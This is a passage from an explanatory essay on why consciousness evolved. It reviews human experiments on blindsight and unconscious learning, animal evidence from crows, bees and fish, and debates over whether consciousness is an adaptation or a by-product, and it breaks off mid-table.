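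Several studies of patients fit this explanation. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, reproduced the usual signs of blindsight in a patient, GR, then found that her correct answers seemed to depend on weak conscious vision. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, tested a patient, SL, whose primary visual cortex was completely destroyed on one side. She seemed to have blindsight when her only options were to say she had seen something or had guessed. When she used a scale that included faint impressions, her correct answers were associated with some awareness. The review *The nature of blindsight* notes that some patients do better when asked whether they are "aware" of a signal than when asked whether they "see" it.

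Cautious reporting does not explain every case of blindsight. In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Michel and Lau accept that some patients have some awareness of some stimuli, but argue that in other cases awareness is clearly worse than the patient's accuracy would suggest. *From Cortical Blindness to Conscious Visual Perception* describes patients who do better with certain stimuli on the blind side than on the normal side, which would be odd if blind-side vision were just a fainter version of normal vision. It also mentions an exclusion task, in which a person has to give an answer other than the true location of the stimulus. People with normal vision find this easier as the stimulus becomes clearer, but performance on the blind side got worse. The information seemed to influence the patients' answers even though they could not use it to avoid the true location.

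Islands of surviving visual cortex explain what some patients can do, but not what patients can do when researchers have found no working tissue there. Since most studies of blindsight examine a single patient, each explanation may be right for different people. Either way, these patients have lost most or all of their visual experience but kept a surprising amount of useful vision.

### Unseen words, sums and scenes

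Experimenters can make healthy people miss a stimulus by masking it. In 1998 Dehaene, Naccache and others asked people to press one key for numbers above five and another for numbers below it. People responded faster when a masked number, shown for 43 milliseconds beforehand, was on the same side of five as the number they were judging. Critics suspected that people had just learned to link certain digits with certain keys, but the effect also occurred with digits they had never had to respond to. People therefore seem to process some of a number's meaning without being aware of the number.

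The psychologist Ran Hassin went much further, arguing in *Yes It Can* (2013) that unconscious processes can perform every basic high-level function that conscious ones can. Part of his evidence came from experiments that he, Asael Sklar and others published in 2012, using continuous flash suppression. In this method, one eye sees rapidly changing patterns, which can keep an image shown to the other eye out of awareness for seconds. People became aware of odd phrases such as "I ironed coffee" sooner than sensible ones, which suggests that they had combined the meanings of the words before consciously seeing them. Unseen sums such as "9 − 3 − 4" made people quicker to read out the answer, 2.

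Later studies gave these claims little support. Hugh Rabagliati and colleagues tried to reproduce the result for phrases in ten experiments, published in 2018. They found no evidence that people understood unseen words or phrases, although the length of a phrase and the familiarity of its alphabet had an effect. Their simulations suggested that a common way of discarding extreme response times had made false positives more likely. The same year, Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann reanalysed the data on sums and found only weak evidence that people had worked them out.

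Later experiments also cast doubt on the claim that people can combine the parts of a picture without consciousness. In 2011 Liad Mudrik and colleagues reported that scenes containing an out-of-place object overcame suppression faster than ordinary scenes. Moors and others could not reproduce this, and when Mudrik and Natalie Biderman repeated a related experiment with masked scenes, they found evidence against the effect.

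Results can also depend on how researchers decide who was unaware. In *Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task?*, Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues (2022) re-examined a task in which people see unfamiliar figures paired with pleasant or unpleasant things while they are busy with something else. When several laboratories repeated the task with 1,478 adults, those who had not noticed the pairings by the original criterion still came to like the figures slightly more or less, depending on the pairing. With other criteria, the effect was absent. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* describes the same pattern in research on unseen stimuli, where several effects disappeared once people could report partial awareness.

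One claim that has held up in a large test is that people can briefly remember something they did not consciously see. In *Replicating the unconscious working memory effect* (Vadillo, Soto and colleagues, 2026), 531 people in 19 laboratories looked at a faint striped pattern and reported two seconds later which way it was tilted relative to a second pattern. When they said they had seen nothing, they got the tilt right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People who were better at detecting the pattern also remembered its tilt better, but the researchers calculated that someone unable to detect it at all would still be right about 52% of the time.

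An earlier experiment reported in *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity* had found a much larger effect. When its 21 participants rated a target as unseen, they still picked its exact position 25.6% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing, after delays of up to four seconds. However, they were also fairly good at detecting whether there had been a target, so some "unseen" targets may have been faintly visible. The larger study suggests that unseen information can last for seconds, but only enough to make a small difference.

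### Learning which action pays

In instrumental learning, an animal learns from reward by connecting what it perceived, what it did and what happened next. Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues (2008), in *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, reported that people could do this with cues they never saw. On each trial, a symbol flashed for 33 or 50 milliseconds between two masking patterns. The participant then made either a safe response, which brought nothing, or a risky one, which won a pound, lost a pound or had no effect, depending on the symbol. By the end, the 20 participants were choosing correctly 63% of the time. They won £7.50 on average and later preferred the rewarded symbols to the punished ones. Yet they were right only 48% of the time when asked whether two masked symbols were different.

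Lina Skora and her co-workers have since cast serious doubt on this result. In *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans* (Skora, Yeomans and colleagues, 2020), they found no learning in a more sensitive version of the task, or when they used continuous flash suppression, which allowed the cue, action and reward to overlap in time. They then planned an exact repeat of the original experiment in *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning* (Skora, Livermore and colleagues, 2020). FORRT, an organisation that records replications, lists this one as failed.

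The clearest comparison is in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding* (Skora, Scott and Jocham, 2024). Participants learned to approach one symbol and avoid another, with the symbols sometimes in plain view and sometimes masked. After every masked trial, the researchers asked whether the symbol had been symmetrical and whether the participant had any confidence in the answer, even a hunch. They excluded trials answered correctly with any confidence, as well as 12 participants who had too many such trials. The main analysis included 25 of the 38 participants.

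The researchers measured learning with d′, a score that is 0 when people cannot tell the symbols apart. Cohen's d, in the table below, is the average score divided by the spread between participants, and people usually call a value of 0.8 large.

| Stage | Average d′ | Roughly equivalent accuracy | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning with visible symbols | 2.90 | 93% | 2.10 |
| Learning with masked symbols | 0.03 | 51% | 0.07 |
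| Masked symbols after visible training | −0.26 | 45% | −0.20 |

The result in the last row is the most surprising, because these people already knew which symbol to approach. But that estimate is also the least certain, with a standard error of 0.27. The true d′ could be about 0.3 (56% correct), as large as the effect Vadillo and colleagues found for memory. For learning with masked symbols, the data rule out accuracy much above 53%, and so rule out an effect like the one Pessiglione and colleagues reported.

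Skora and others also looked for learning that did not yet show in behaviour. The heart normally slows more after bad news than after good news. In *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning* (Skora, Livermore and colleagues, 2022), the gap between heartbeats was about 23 milliseconds longer after a loss than after a win when people had seen the cue. When the cue was unseen, the difference was less than one millisecond in the 27 people analysed, and choices showed no learning (d′ of 0.07).

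Even habits seem to need a visible cue. Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025), in *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, trained 100 people to accept or reject ice creams in response to symbols until they were almost always right. The researchers then changed which ice cream was worth having. Among the 75 people analysed, those shown visible symbols were 86% correct when the old response still worked but 54% correct when they had to accept what they had learned to reject. With masked symbols, people were 46% and 44% correct. A habit should have made them more accurate when the old response still worked, but they mostly just rejected more often. This seems to count against the idea that consciousness matters only until a routine takes over, though a routine may need a cue that the person sees and still run without attention.

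Researchers disagree about whether awareness is the deciding factor in instrumental conditioning. Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, found in two experiments that people learned from unseen cues, but only when they were attending to the place where the cue appeared. By contrast, Reber, Samimizad and Mormann (2018), in *Cue discriminability predicts instrumental conditioning*, tested four levels of cue visibility and found that the more easily people could tell the cues apart, the better they learned.

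Motivation may need less awareness than learning. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* describes people who gripped a handle harder for a larger sum of money even though they had not consciously seen the picture showing the sum. Former opioid addicts pressed a lever to receive doses of morphine so small that they said they could not feel them. This result is evidence against the view that a reward works only by feeling good, unless the addicts felt something too faint to report.

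### Learning across a gap

Trace conditioning requires a person to connect two events separated by a gap in time. In the standard version, a tone sounds and stops, and a puff of air hits the eye after half a second or a second of silence. People gradually learn to blink before the puff. In delay conditioning, the tone is still sounding when the puff arrives.

People can learn to blink at a tone that predicts a puff of air to the eye. In delay conditioning the tone lasts until the puff, and in trace conditioning a silent gap separates them. In 1998 Robert Clark and Larry Squire reported that people with amnesia caused by damage to the hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories of events, learned in delay conditioning but not in trace conditioning. Healthy volunteers watched a silent film during the training and answered questions afterwards. They learned in delay conditioning whether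 or not they had noticed that the tone predicted the puff, but in trace conditioning only if they had noticed. Peter Lovibond and colleagues later found that, in both versions, only people who noticed the relationship learned, so the contrast may be less sharp than it first appeared.

Everyone in these experiments heard the tone and felt the puff, but some did not know that the two were connected. Skora's participants saw their winnings but not the cue. The distinction matters because, as Höhmann and colleagues point out, people can learn from reward when they see the cues clearly but cannot state the rule. Some patients with amnesia can also form habits through practice without being able to describe the task.

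The gap between cue and outcome may not be what prevents unconscious learning. Skora's participants failed to learn even when the cue and the reward overlapped, and participants in the study by Vadillo and colleagues retained a little unseen information for two seconds. Noticing the connection may instead be part of the learning or a result of it. In 2009, Tristán Bekinschtein and colleagues found trace conditioning in some patients diagnosed as vegetative but none in people under anaesthetic. Either the patients who learned were conscious to some degree, or trace conditioning can occur without consciousness.

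### What a failure can show

The methods can mislead in both directions. When people are cautious about reporting a faint impression, as in the example of the flashes, conscious processing looks unconscious. *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis* (Phillips, 2021) draws on an experiment by Megan Peters and Hakwan Lau in which healthy people could bet sensibly on their answers as soon as they could answer better than chance. That result leaves little room for perception without any awareness.

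Strict tests of awareness can lead researchers to underestimate unconscious perception. *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* argues that many procedures are too reluctant to classify perception as unconscious. Skora and colleagues, for example, count a hunch as awareness, although an unconscious process would be expected to produce hunches. They also remove masked trials only when the answer about symmetry was both confident and correct. Because one symbol in each pair was symmetrical and the other was not, this removes trials on which participants had picked up information about the symbol. The procedure would therefore have made any small unconscious effect look smaller.

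Masking also weakens the signal, so a masked symbol may fail to guide a choice because too little of the signal reaches the brain's decision systems, whether or not the person experiences the symbol. Höhmann and colleagues acknowledge that their masks may have been too strong. The ideal experiment would keep the signal equally strong and vary only awareness. Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham seemed to have done this in 2006, with two conditions in which people were equally accurate but reported seeing the stimulus more often in one. The difference disappeared in a later replication that used a measure free of response bias.

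The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that consciousness and signal strength can always be separated. In *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, he compares controlling for signal strength to controlling for bone length when testing whether tall people have an advantage at basketball. If being conscious of something consists partly in having a strong signal of it, controlling for signal strength removes the thing being studied.

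Even a perfect experiment would not show whether the lack of conscious experience caused the failure to learn. A stimulus that does not become conscious also does not trigger ignition, and ignition itself might connect a symbol with an action and its reward, whether or not any experience accompanies it.

The experiments on reward are also weak evidence about pleasure and pain. Skora's experiments tested whether people need to see the cue, and participants always saw whether they had won or lost. Moncoucy and colleagues say that Skora's work shows "rather decisively" that this kind of learning needs awareness. They also suggest that people have to feel rewards to make full use of them, but the experiments did not test whether the reward has to feel good.

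| Task | Performance without reported awareness | Bearing on the hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching for things and avoiding obstacles | Good in Helen and TN, though awareness is disputed | Hurts the view that moving animals need visual experience to guide action, unless the midbrain supplies some |
| Judging whether a number is above or below five | Small effect on speed | Fits workspace theory, in which specialised processes work without awareness |
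| Understanding phrases, doing sums, spotting an odd object in a scene | Early successes mostly failed to replicate | Helps the view that combining new information needs consciousness, but only weakly, since masks also weaken the signal |
| Remembering a pattern for two seconds | 55% correct, against 50% by chance | Mildly hurts the view that information lasts only if it enters the workspace |
| Working for a reward | Unseen money and unfelt morphine both raise effort | Hurts the view that rewards motivate only by being felt |
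| Learning which action pays | None in Skora's experiments, though two other groups report some | Helps hypotheses about learning and information sharing, including Fitch's |
| Using a trained response or habit | None detected, though a modest effect remains possible | Helps the view that consciousness serves the choice of action, and hurts the view that it matters only for new tasks |
| Learning that one event predicts another after a gap | Usually fails in people who do not notice the connection | Helps hypotheses about learning, though the hippocampus may be what matters |

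## What can other animals show about when and why consciousness evolved?

Experiments on people may reveal little about the first conscious animals, so researchers also compare species, as biologists do to study the origins of other traits. Birds, bats and insects all have wings, but their common ancestors did not, so wings evolved separately in each group. Each time, they evolved in animals that took to the air, which is good evidence that wings are for flying.

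Researchers could reason about consciousness in the same way. Suppose that octopuses and mammals are both conscious but that their last common ancestor was not. De Weerd and Dung (2025) point out in *How to Live in the Moment* that if consciousness did the same job in both, that would be tentative evidence that this job is part of what consciousness is. Each further independent origin would strengthen the case, but the number of species matters much less. If all birds inherited consciousness from one ancestor, thousands of species would count as a single origin.

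Comparing species is of little use if only humans are conscious, or if every living thing is. Mikhalevich (2025), in *Consciousness at sea*, notes that consciousness would then have arisen only once, and one origin is not enough to show a pattern.

### Learning without limits

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, who tie experience to learning, have made the most detailed proposal about which ability to look for. They borrowed their method from the chemist Tibor Gánti, who wanted to describe the simplest possible living thing. Gánti listed eight capacities that most scientists attribute to life, such as metabolism and reproduction, then looked for one observable ability that a system could have only if it had all eight. He chose the ability to pass on an open-ended range of variations.

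Ginsburg and Jablonka drew up a similar list for consciousness. A conscious animal perceives objects as wholes with distinguishable parts, and the value it gives them can change. It attends to some things and ignores others, represents its body and the world, and holds on to a perception for a while. It also controls its actions flexibly, distinguishes itself from everything else, and shares information across its brain. They argue that unlimited associative learning requires all of this. They gave it that name because an animal capable of it could form more associations than it would ever have time to learn.

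This kind of learning has four components, which an invented bird can illustrate.

| Component | Example |
|---|---|
| Learning about new combinations of features | The bird learns that fruit that is both red and smooth is good, though red fruit and smooth fruit in general are not |
| Changing the value of what it has learned | It eats the fruit in one wood and avoids it in another, where the fruit is bitter |
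| Learning across a gap in time | It learns that a certain rustle means a hawk, though the rustle stops before the hawk appears |
| Building on earlier lessons | Having learned that the fruit is good, it learns to follow a call that leads to the fruit |

An animal that can only link a single sound with a shock does not qualify. The marker applies to species, so an individual need not show it at every age. Babies feel hunger before they have learned much, and Ginsburg and Jablonka's explanation is that they are born with a brain that evolved for such learning.

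Jablonka and Ginsburg report in *Consciousness: its goals, its functions and the emergence of a new category of selection* (2025) that this ability has been found in every vertebrate tested, in some arthropods (the group that includes insects, spiders and crabs), and in octopuses, cuttlefish and squid. Fossils suggest that vertebrates and arthropods had the necessary brain structures in the Cambrian period, about 540 to 485 million years ago, when most of the main animal groups appeared. Octopuses and their relatives appear in the fossil record about 250 million years later, when fish were hunting them. Jablonka and Ginsburg therefore count two origins if vertebrates and arthropods inherited the ability from a common ancestor, and three if they did not.

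Jablonka and Ginsburg think this kind of learning helped to drive the burst of new animal forms in the Cambrian, because animals that learned better were better at hunting and at escaping predators. But their dates for this learning are also dates for consciousness only if the learning never occurs without conscious experience.

*Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* (Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2020) argues that some of the theory's predictions can be tested in people. Masking a stimulus should prevent unlimited learning about it but leave simpler learning intact, and people with blindsight should show the same pattern on their blind side. The evidence so far only partly fits. The review *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness* cites experiments in which people learned to fear stimuli they had not consciously perceived, as the theory would predict. But Skora's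 participants could not learn which of two masked symbols to approach, which looks like one of the simpler kinds of learning. A better test would give the same people simple and complex learning tasks with the same masked stimuli.

### Choosers that shape other species

Jablonka and Ginsburg's newest idea, "mental selection", is that conscious animals changed the evolution of the organisms around them. Stick insects look like twigs or leaves in shape, colour and texture, and sway when a breeze moves the leaves. Predators had to perceive the whole pattern to pick out and eat the poorer copies. The male peacock spider raises his third pair of legs, spreads brightly coloured flaps and vibrates them, and a female he fails to impress may eat him. Bee orchids resemble female bees closely enough to attract males. Jablonka and Ginsburg think the bee must be able to feel, although the flower cannot.

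Darwin also thought that choosing a mate required mental powers, and he found no sign of mate choice in simple animals such as jellyfish and segmented worms. Jablonka and Ginsburg argue that elaborate signals could not have evolved without conscious choosers, and that similar signals on another planet would be a sign of conscious life there.

These examples show that the choosers can tell good copies from bad ones and prefer one to the other. But blindsight suggests that telling things apart does not always require conscious experience. A female spider that preferred vibrating blue flaps without feeling anything would put the same selection pressure on males as one that enjoyed the display.

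Jablonka and Ginsburg also describe a more direct benefit, which is that feelings can change before the body's condition does. A thirsty antelope feels relief many minutes before the water it drinks has restored its salt balance, so it can leave a water hole before a lion arrives. Feelings can also lag behind, as when an injured animal feels no pain until it has escaped. This flexibility is useful, but an unfelt signal could provide it too.

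Feelings can also harm an animal. Missing a predator is more dangerous than fleeing from nothing, so animals that learn from partial signs of danger will tend to overreact. Jablonka and Ginsburg think that the first conscious animals suffered more than was good for them, and that active forgetting evolved partly to limit this harm.

### The alarm that came first

Newen and Montemayor think that feeling is older and simpler than this. Their ALARM theory starts with the regulation of the body. An animal that is slowly getting warmer can sweat a little more. If it suddenly enters a very hot place, sweating more is too slow, and its brain has to give the heat signal complete priority so that the animal flees. They propose that the first experiences were alarms of this kind, such as pain and suffocation. This basic arousal needs only short-term memory, simple learning and the older parts of the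 brain.

General alertness evolved later and let an animal choose what to attend to. Ruhr University Bochum's *Why Do We Have a Consciousness?* (2025) gives the example of someone who notices smoke during a conversation, concentrates on it and looks for its source. This kind of attention, combined with long-term memory, lets people learn that smoke comes from fire.

The third is reflexive self-consciousness, which Newen and Montemayor regard as alertness with new contents rather than a new kind of experience. The cook's urge to drop the scalding dish is basic arousal. General alertness lets the cook consider that dropping it might burn somebody or get the cook fired. Self-consciousness adds a different kind of reason, such as wanting others to admire how much pain one can bear. Newen thinks that simple forms of self-consciousness developed alongside the other two, so the three did not evolve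 in a strict sequence.

Some animals seem to have a form of self-consciousness. The psychologist Robert Hampton showed rhesus monkeys a picture and, after a delay, asked them to find it among four pictures. They got a large reward for choosing correctly and nothing for choosing wrongly, but they could decline the test for a small reward. They declined more often after long delays, as if they knew they had forgotten the picture.

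Newen and Montemayor's theory allows for an animal that feels pain but cannot do unlimited learning, while Jablonka and Ginsburg think an animal can evaluate things by feeling only if it has all the other abilities too. Humphrey objects that unlimited learning shows only intelligence, and that experience came later, in some birds and mammals. An animal that felt pain but could learn only simple lessons would settle the first dispute, if anyone could establish that it felt pain.

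### Two crows and a grey square

The best-known evidence from outside the mammals comes from two carrion crows, studied in *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird* (Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert, 2020). *The conscious crow* (Güntürkün, 2021) explains the design. On half the trials, a grey square appeared on a screen, sometimes so faint that the crows detected it only about half the time. After 2.5 seconds, a red or blue signal appeared. If the crows had seen a square, they had to respond to red and not to blue, and if they had not, the rule was reversed. They could not prepare a movement during the delay because they did not know which colour would appear.

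The researchers recorded from 488 nerve cells in a part of the crow's forebrain that functions much like the human prefrontal cortex, and 262 of them responded to the task. Some fired when the square appeared, and their activity followed its brightness but predicted the crow's answer poorly. Others fired mainly during the delay and predicted the answer, even when a crow wrongly reported a square. Nieder and his co-workers concluded that this later activity corresponds to what the crow consciously sees.

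Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, replies that this activity marks what the crow decides. Any animal that has to choose based on a faint signal will sometimes make different choices when the signal is the same, and something in its brain must differ between those choices. Researchers have found similar cells in other species without taking them as a sign of experience. Gutfreund's reading is made more plausible by a follow-up study, which *Conscious birds* (Maldarelli and Güntürkün, 2025) describes, of cells in the same region that fired when a crow reported that there was no square. The birds had learned to report absence too, so these cells look like part of a decision, although a crow might also be conscious that nothing is there.

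When researchers showed pigeons flashing lights that can appear to move either sideways or up and down, the birds' reports switched between the two, much as people's perception does. The pigeon's forebrain also has a few densely connected hubs linked to many specialised areas, as the global workspace theory requires. But Maldarelli and Güntürkün acknowledge that theories based on a global workspace, local loops or integrated information could each explain the crow results.

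The ancestors of crows and humans separated about 320 million years ago. Nieder thinks that conscious perception may have existed by then and passed to both, or may have evolved separately in each. If both inherited it, crows show that it is old but not that it evolved more than once. If it evolved twice, whatever crows and primates both needed it for is a good candidate for its function. Güntürkün adds that invertebrates have similar brain networks. He suggests that consciousness in its simplest form might just help an animal keep track of what currently matters among distractions.

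### Optimistic bees and a fish at the mirror

Insects would make a valuable comparison because they are so distantly related to us. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence, including an experiment on what looks like optimism in bumblebees. The bees learned that a blue target on the left held sugar water and a green one on the right did not. They flew straight to blue and hesitated at green. They took an intermediate time to reach a turquoise target placed in the middle, but flew to it sooner if they had just received a surprise drop of sugar solution, only five microlitres. The effect depended on dopamine, a chemical also involved in reward in humans.

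The sugar may just have made the bees more eager. Chittka and colleagues cite later work that tested this explanation and still favoured an optimistic judgement. But the results don't show whether the bees' optimism feels like anything.

Bumblebees also roll small balls repeatedly without any reward, and young bees do so more than old ones, which resembles play in mammals. In another experiment, honeybees received sugar for correct choices and bitter quinine for mistakes, but could leave a trial without choosing. They left more often when the choice was hard, which raised their success rate, and they did the same in a new task. They may have known that they were unsure, as Hampton's monkeys seemed to, or they may only have learned which displays tended to lead to quinine.

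Research on learned helplessness is a reason to be cautious about inferring feelings from behavior. Animals given inescapable shocks often stop trying to escape, even when escape becomes possible. Researchers have also produced this despair-like behavior in rats with severed spinal cords and in headless cockroaches. Chittka and colleagues reply that antidepressants relieve similar states in some intact insects, and probably would not work in a body cut off from its brain.

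One proposal for a more discriminating test of consciousness uses surprise. In people, the brain reacts to a single odd tone even when the person is unconscious. A break in a longer pattern, such as CCCC after several rounds of CCCA, produces a brain response that researchers link to awareness. So far, researchers have tested fruit flies only with the first kind of surprise. A response to the second would strengthen the case that flies are conscious, and the lack of one would count against it, though a fly might also fail because it cannot remember the pattern.

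In the mirror test, an experimenter marks an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror, then watches whether it tries to remove the mark. *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* lists chimpanzees, bottlenose dolphins, Asian elephants and magpies among the animals that have reportedly passed. In 2019, researchers reported that the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish, had also passed. Wrasse that could see a coloured mark on their throat in a mirror were much more likely to scrape their throat than wrasse with a transparent mark.

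Gordon Gallup, the psychologist who devised the test, was among those who doubted that the fish recognised themselves. A coloured spot looks like a parasite, so the wrasse may have been responding to a parasite on what they took for another fish. That would explain an attack on the mirror better than it explains why they scraped their own throats. Masanori Kohda and his co-workers, who had run the first study, later tested 14 more fish. All scraped at a brown mark when they had a mirror, but blue and green marks had no effect. Wrasse may care only about marks that look like parasites, or the sight of such a mark may set off a fixed response.

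The mirror test has problems in any species. Chittka and colleagues point out that there are no mirrors in the wild, and that an animal that gets used to its reflection and stops treating it as a stranger may already have recognised itself. Certain paper wasps, which know one another by their faces, touched the mirror more when they had a visible mark but did not groom the mark. They may have taken the reflection for an unfamiliar wasp. Passing the test shows at most that an animal has a concept of its own body, which is more than it would need to feel pain.

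### No agreed test

Mikhalevich calls the general difficulty the "measurement problem". To find out what consciousness evolved for, researchers have to know which animals have it. That requires reliable signs of consciousness, and choosing the signs requires a theory of what consciousness is or does. But researchers need evidence from many species to decide between theories.

Researchers commonly look for consciousness in animals in one of three ways. They can adopt a theory and apply it to animals, but a theory that requires a mammalian cortex excludes octopuses before anyone has studied them. They can look for a marker such as unlimited learning without adopting a theory, but then they have little reason to trust the marker. The philosopher Jonathan Birch favours a middle course, which assumes only that conscious experience helps with certain abilities and leaves the list of those abilities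 open to revision.

Gutfreund describes an experiment in which rhesus monkeys saw a square flash on one side of a screen before a target appeared on the other. When the square lasted 400 milliseconds, the monkeys learned to look to the opposite side and found the target faster. When it lasted 17 milliseconds, it drew their eyes toward the square and slowed them down. People showed the same two patterns, and said they had seen the square only when it lasted 400 milliseconds.

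Gutfreund objects that this assumes what it is meant to show, that an animal that responds like a human also has experiences like a human's. He thinks no experiment could settle whether it does. His standard is very strict, since people also rely on behaviour and brains to judge that babies feel pain. The inference is more reasonable for macaques because they are closely related to humans. It is weaker for distant relatives such as bees and octopuses, but those are the animals that could show that consciousness evolved more than once.

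Mikhalevich describes a more hopeful comparison with temperature. Early scientists had neither a good theory of heat nor reliable thermometers, and they used each to improve the other. But they could check thermometers against one another in any material they chose, whereas consciousness researchers can check their markers against reports only in humans.

### Starting from evolution

The philosopher Walter Veit thinks researchers are wrong to start with theories of human consciousness and then apply them to animals, because they may mistake human peculiarities for essential features of consciousness. For any other trait, biologists would ask what it does for the organisms that have it.

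Veit's answer begins in the Cambrian, when bodies became more complex. Animals could do more things and had to make more trade-offs between them, such as whether to spend energy on fighting an infection or on raiding a nest. He calls this burden "pathological complexity" and argues that feelings evolved to manage it by letting animals compare actions as better or worse, as Cabanac had proposed for his rats. He thinks the first feelings were faint impulses of good or bad, and that conscious sight and hearing came later. He also suggests that some animals with complex senses and movements, which appeared before the Cambrian, died out because they had no efficient way to evaluate their options.

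De Weerd and Dung object to basing a theory of consciousness on evolutionary reasoning. They argue that even if Cambrian animals needed a common scale of value, that would explain why they had values, not why they felt them. Veit grants that an unfelt scale could have worked, but says that a felt one is more efficient and probably easier to achieve. De Weerd and Dung reply that he gives no evidence for this, and add that plausible evolutionary stories are easy to invent. Humphrey's story, in which experience evolved to help animals understand themselves and one another, starts from the kind of consciousness that Veit considers least basic.

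We cannot decide between such hypotheses from fossils alone. An enlarged braincase is evidence about consciousness only if we already know how consciousness depends on the brain. De Weerd and Dung therefore want the main evidence to come from living animals. For example, Veit's case would be stronger if a brain mechanism for handling trade-offs worked differently when people perceived the options consciously.

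Veit concedes that the field lacks decisive tests and says the realistic aim of his book is to get others to think harder about how consciousness could have evolved. But he maintains that his approach leads to predictions. If biologists measured the trade-offs that elephants or crows face, they could work out which experiences would benefit each species overall, since natural selection would have reduced any whose drawbacks outweighed their benefits. This assumes that experience itself has a drawback, such as energy use, but measurements of brain energy have not isolated one. Anyone could also derive predictions from a rival theory in the same way.

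De Weerd and Dung have the stronger argument about testing, because the experiments they prefer need weaker assumptions, such as that people can usually report what they experience. Veit's worry about starting from humans remains, however, and they accept that it is a real difficulty. They also accept that evolutionary thinking can suggest good hypotheses and help researchers choose which species to study. If arthropods are conscious, for example, researchers should look next at their close relatives, the velvet worms.

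De Weerd and Dung exempt unlimited associative learning from their criticism because Ginsburg and Jablonka took their list of features from existing research on consciousness. But they count ALARM as a possible target because Newen and Montemayor require any good theory to give consciousness a role in survival. Klein and Barron's phenomenal interface and Veit's common scale would both need the same support from living animals.

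Researchers could begin by giving crows, octopuses and bees the monkeys' task with the flashing square, adapted to each animal's senses. Suppose that in all of them a very brief signal still triggered a reflex but no longer supported the same kinds of learning. If these abilities evolved separately in each lineage, that convergence could point to a function. But the strength of the signal could still explain the difference, as it could in the experiments on people.

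## Could consciousness be a by-product with no function of its own?

Comparing species could show that consciousness accompanies certain abilities, but a trait can accompany an ability without contributing to it. Hearts make a sound as they beat, for example, but selection favoured them because they pump blood. Some researchers think consciousness may likewise be a by-product of another trait.

Epiphenomenalism holds that consciousness has no physical effects at all. This is a much stranger claim than that consciousness is a by-product with no function, because even the sound of a heartbeat, a by-product of pumping blood, moves the air. Evidence that pain changes what an animal does would refute epiphenomenalism, but pain could still be a by-product.

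### Triangles under a dome

The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin introduced the word "spandrel" into evolutionary biology in 1979. In St Mark's Basilica in Venice, domes rest on rounded arches, which leave a tapering triangular space wherever two of them meet. Anyone who puts a dome on arches gets these spaces, whether or not they have a use for them. But mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the architect made them to hold mosaics. Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists make the same mistake when they invent a use for every feature of an animal.

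In *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?* (2015), the philosophers Robinson, Maley and Piccinini apply this warning to experience. Researchers have proposed that experience helps with reasoning or learning, but both seem possible without it, and it is hard to say how experience would improve them. Perhaps the search for a function has failed because experience has none. It could be a by-product of some useful trait, or an accident that spread by chance. Either way, it would still have an evolutionary explanation.

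The failure to find a function for consciousness is weak evidence that it has none, because experiments on the question are recent and the benefit could be small. But since consciousness could be a by-product, researchers can't infer that it is useful just because it evolved.

Mikhalevich would therefore ask how consciousness evolved rather than what its adaptive function is. She also rejects the idea that biologists call a trait a by-product when they have run out of explanations. As the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd has argued, a by-product explanation takes more work than an ordinary adaptive one, because biologists have to explain both why selection favoured some other trait and how the body's development links that trait to the by-product.

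Male mammals have nipples as a by-product of selection on females, which use them to feed their young. Embryos of both sexes start to form nipples before the hormones that make a body male take effect, so males get them too. Lloyd similarly explained the female orgasm as a by-product of the development that females share with males, and some scientists saw her explanation as giving up. Nobody has yet given an account of this kind for conscious experience.

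### One trait or two?

Whether male nipples count as an adaptation depends on how a biologist divides the body into traits. A biologist who treats nipples as a single trait of mammals will call them an adaptation, because they evolved for feeding young. One who treats male nipples as a separate trait will call them a by-product. The two can still agree on every fact about how nipples evolved and develop.

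Mikhalevich finds the same difficulty in the theories that say consciousness evolved to make things feel good or bad. Even if selection favoured valence because it helped animals choose, whether it also favoured experience depends on what valence is. On the hedonic view, valence is a felt quality, so it cannot exist without experience. The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks instead that valence is the brain's estimate of how good or bad something is for the animal, which the animal may or may not feel.

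Sea slugs have a circuit that marks what they sense as rewarding or aversive and directs them to approach or withdraw. Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt suspect that this circuit has too few nerve cells to produce feelings. If valence is always felt, as the hedonic view holds, then either they are wrong or the circuit doesn't produce valence. Bacteria also approach and avoid things, so if that were enough to show valence, the hedonic view would imply that bacteria have feelings.

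Evidence from people is mixed. A bad mood that someone hasn't noticed can sway their judgement, but they may still be feeling it. Former addicts worked for doses of morphine that they said they could not feel, which is better evidence that reward can motivate people without being felt.

Mikhalevich argues that experience could be a by-product even if all valence is felt. If a quirk of development made every bird's feathers blue, the blueness would still be a by-product, because the birds would fly just as well with feathers of another colour. Hollow feather shafts do contribute to flight, since birds would fly worse with solid ones. Like the blueness, experience could accompany every case of valence without contributing to what valence does.

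This comparison is less damaging to the hedonic view than it looks, because a blue feather dyed red is still a feather, but on the hedonic view valence can't exist without feeling. A defender of that view has to show that the felt quality moves the animal, rather than an unfelt estimate that the brain makes at the same time. Carruthers thinks that in people the urge to act arises without going through valence.

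If biologists count features as one trait only when selection favoured them for the same job, as Mikhalevich assumes for the sake of argument, the main possibilities are these:

| How experience relates to valence | What experience would be |
|---|---|
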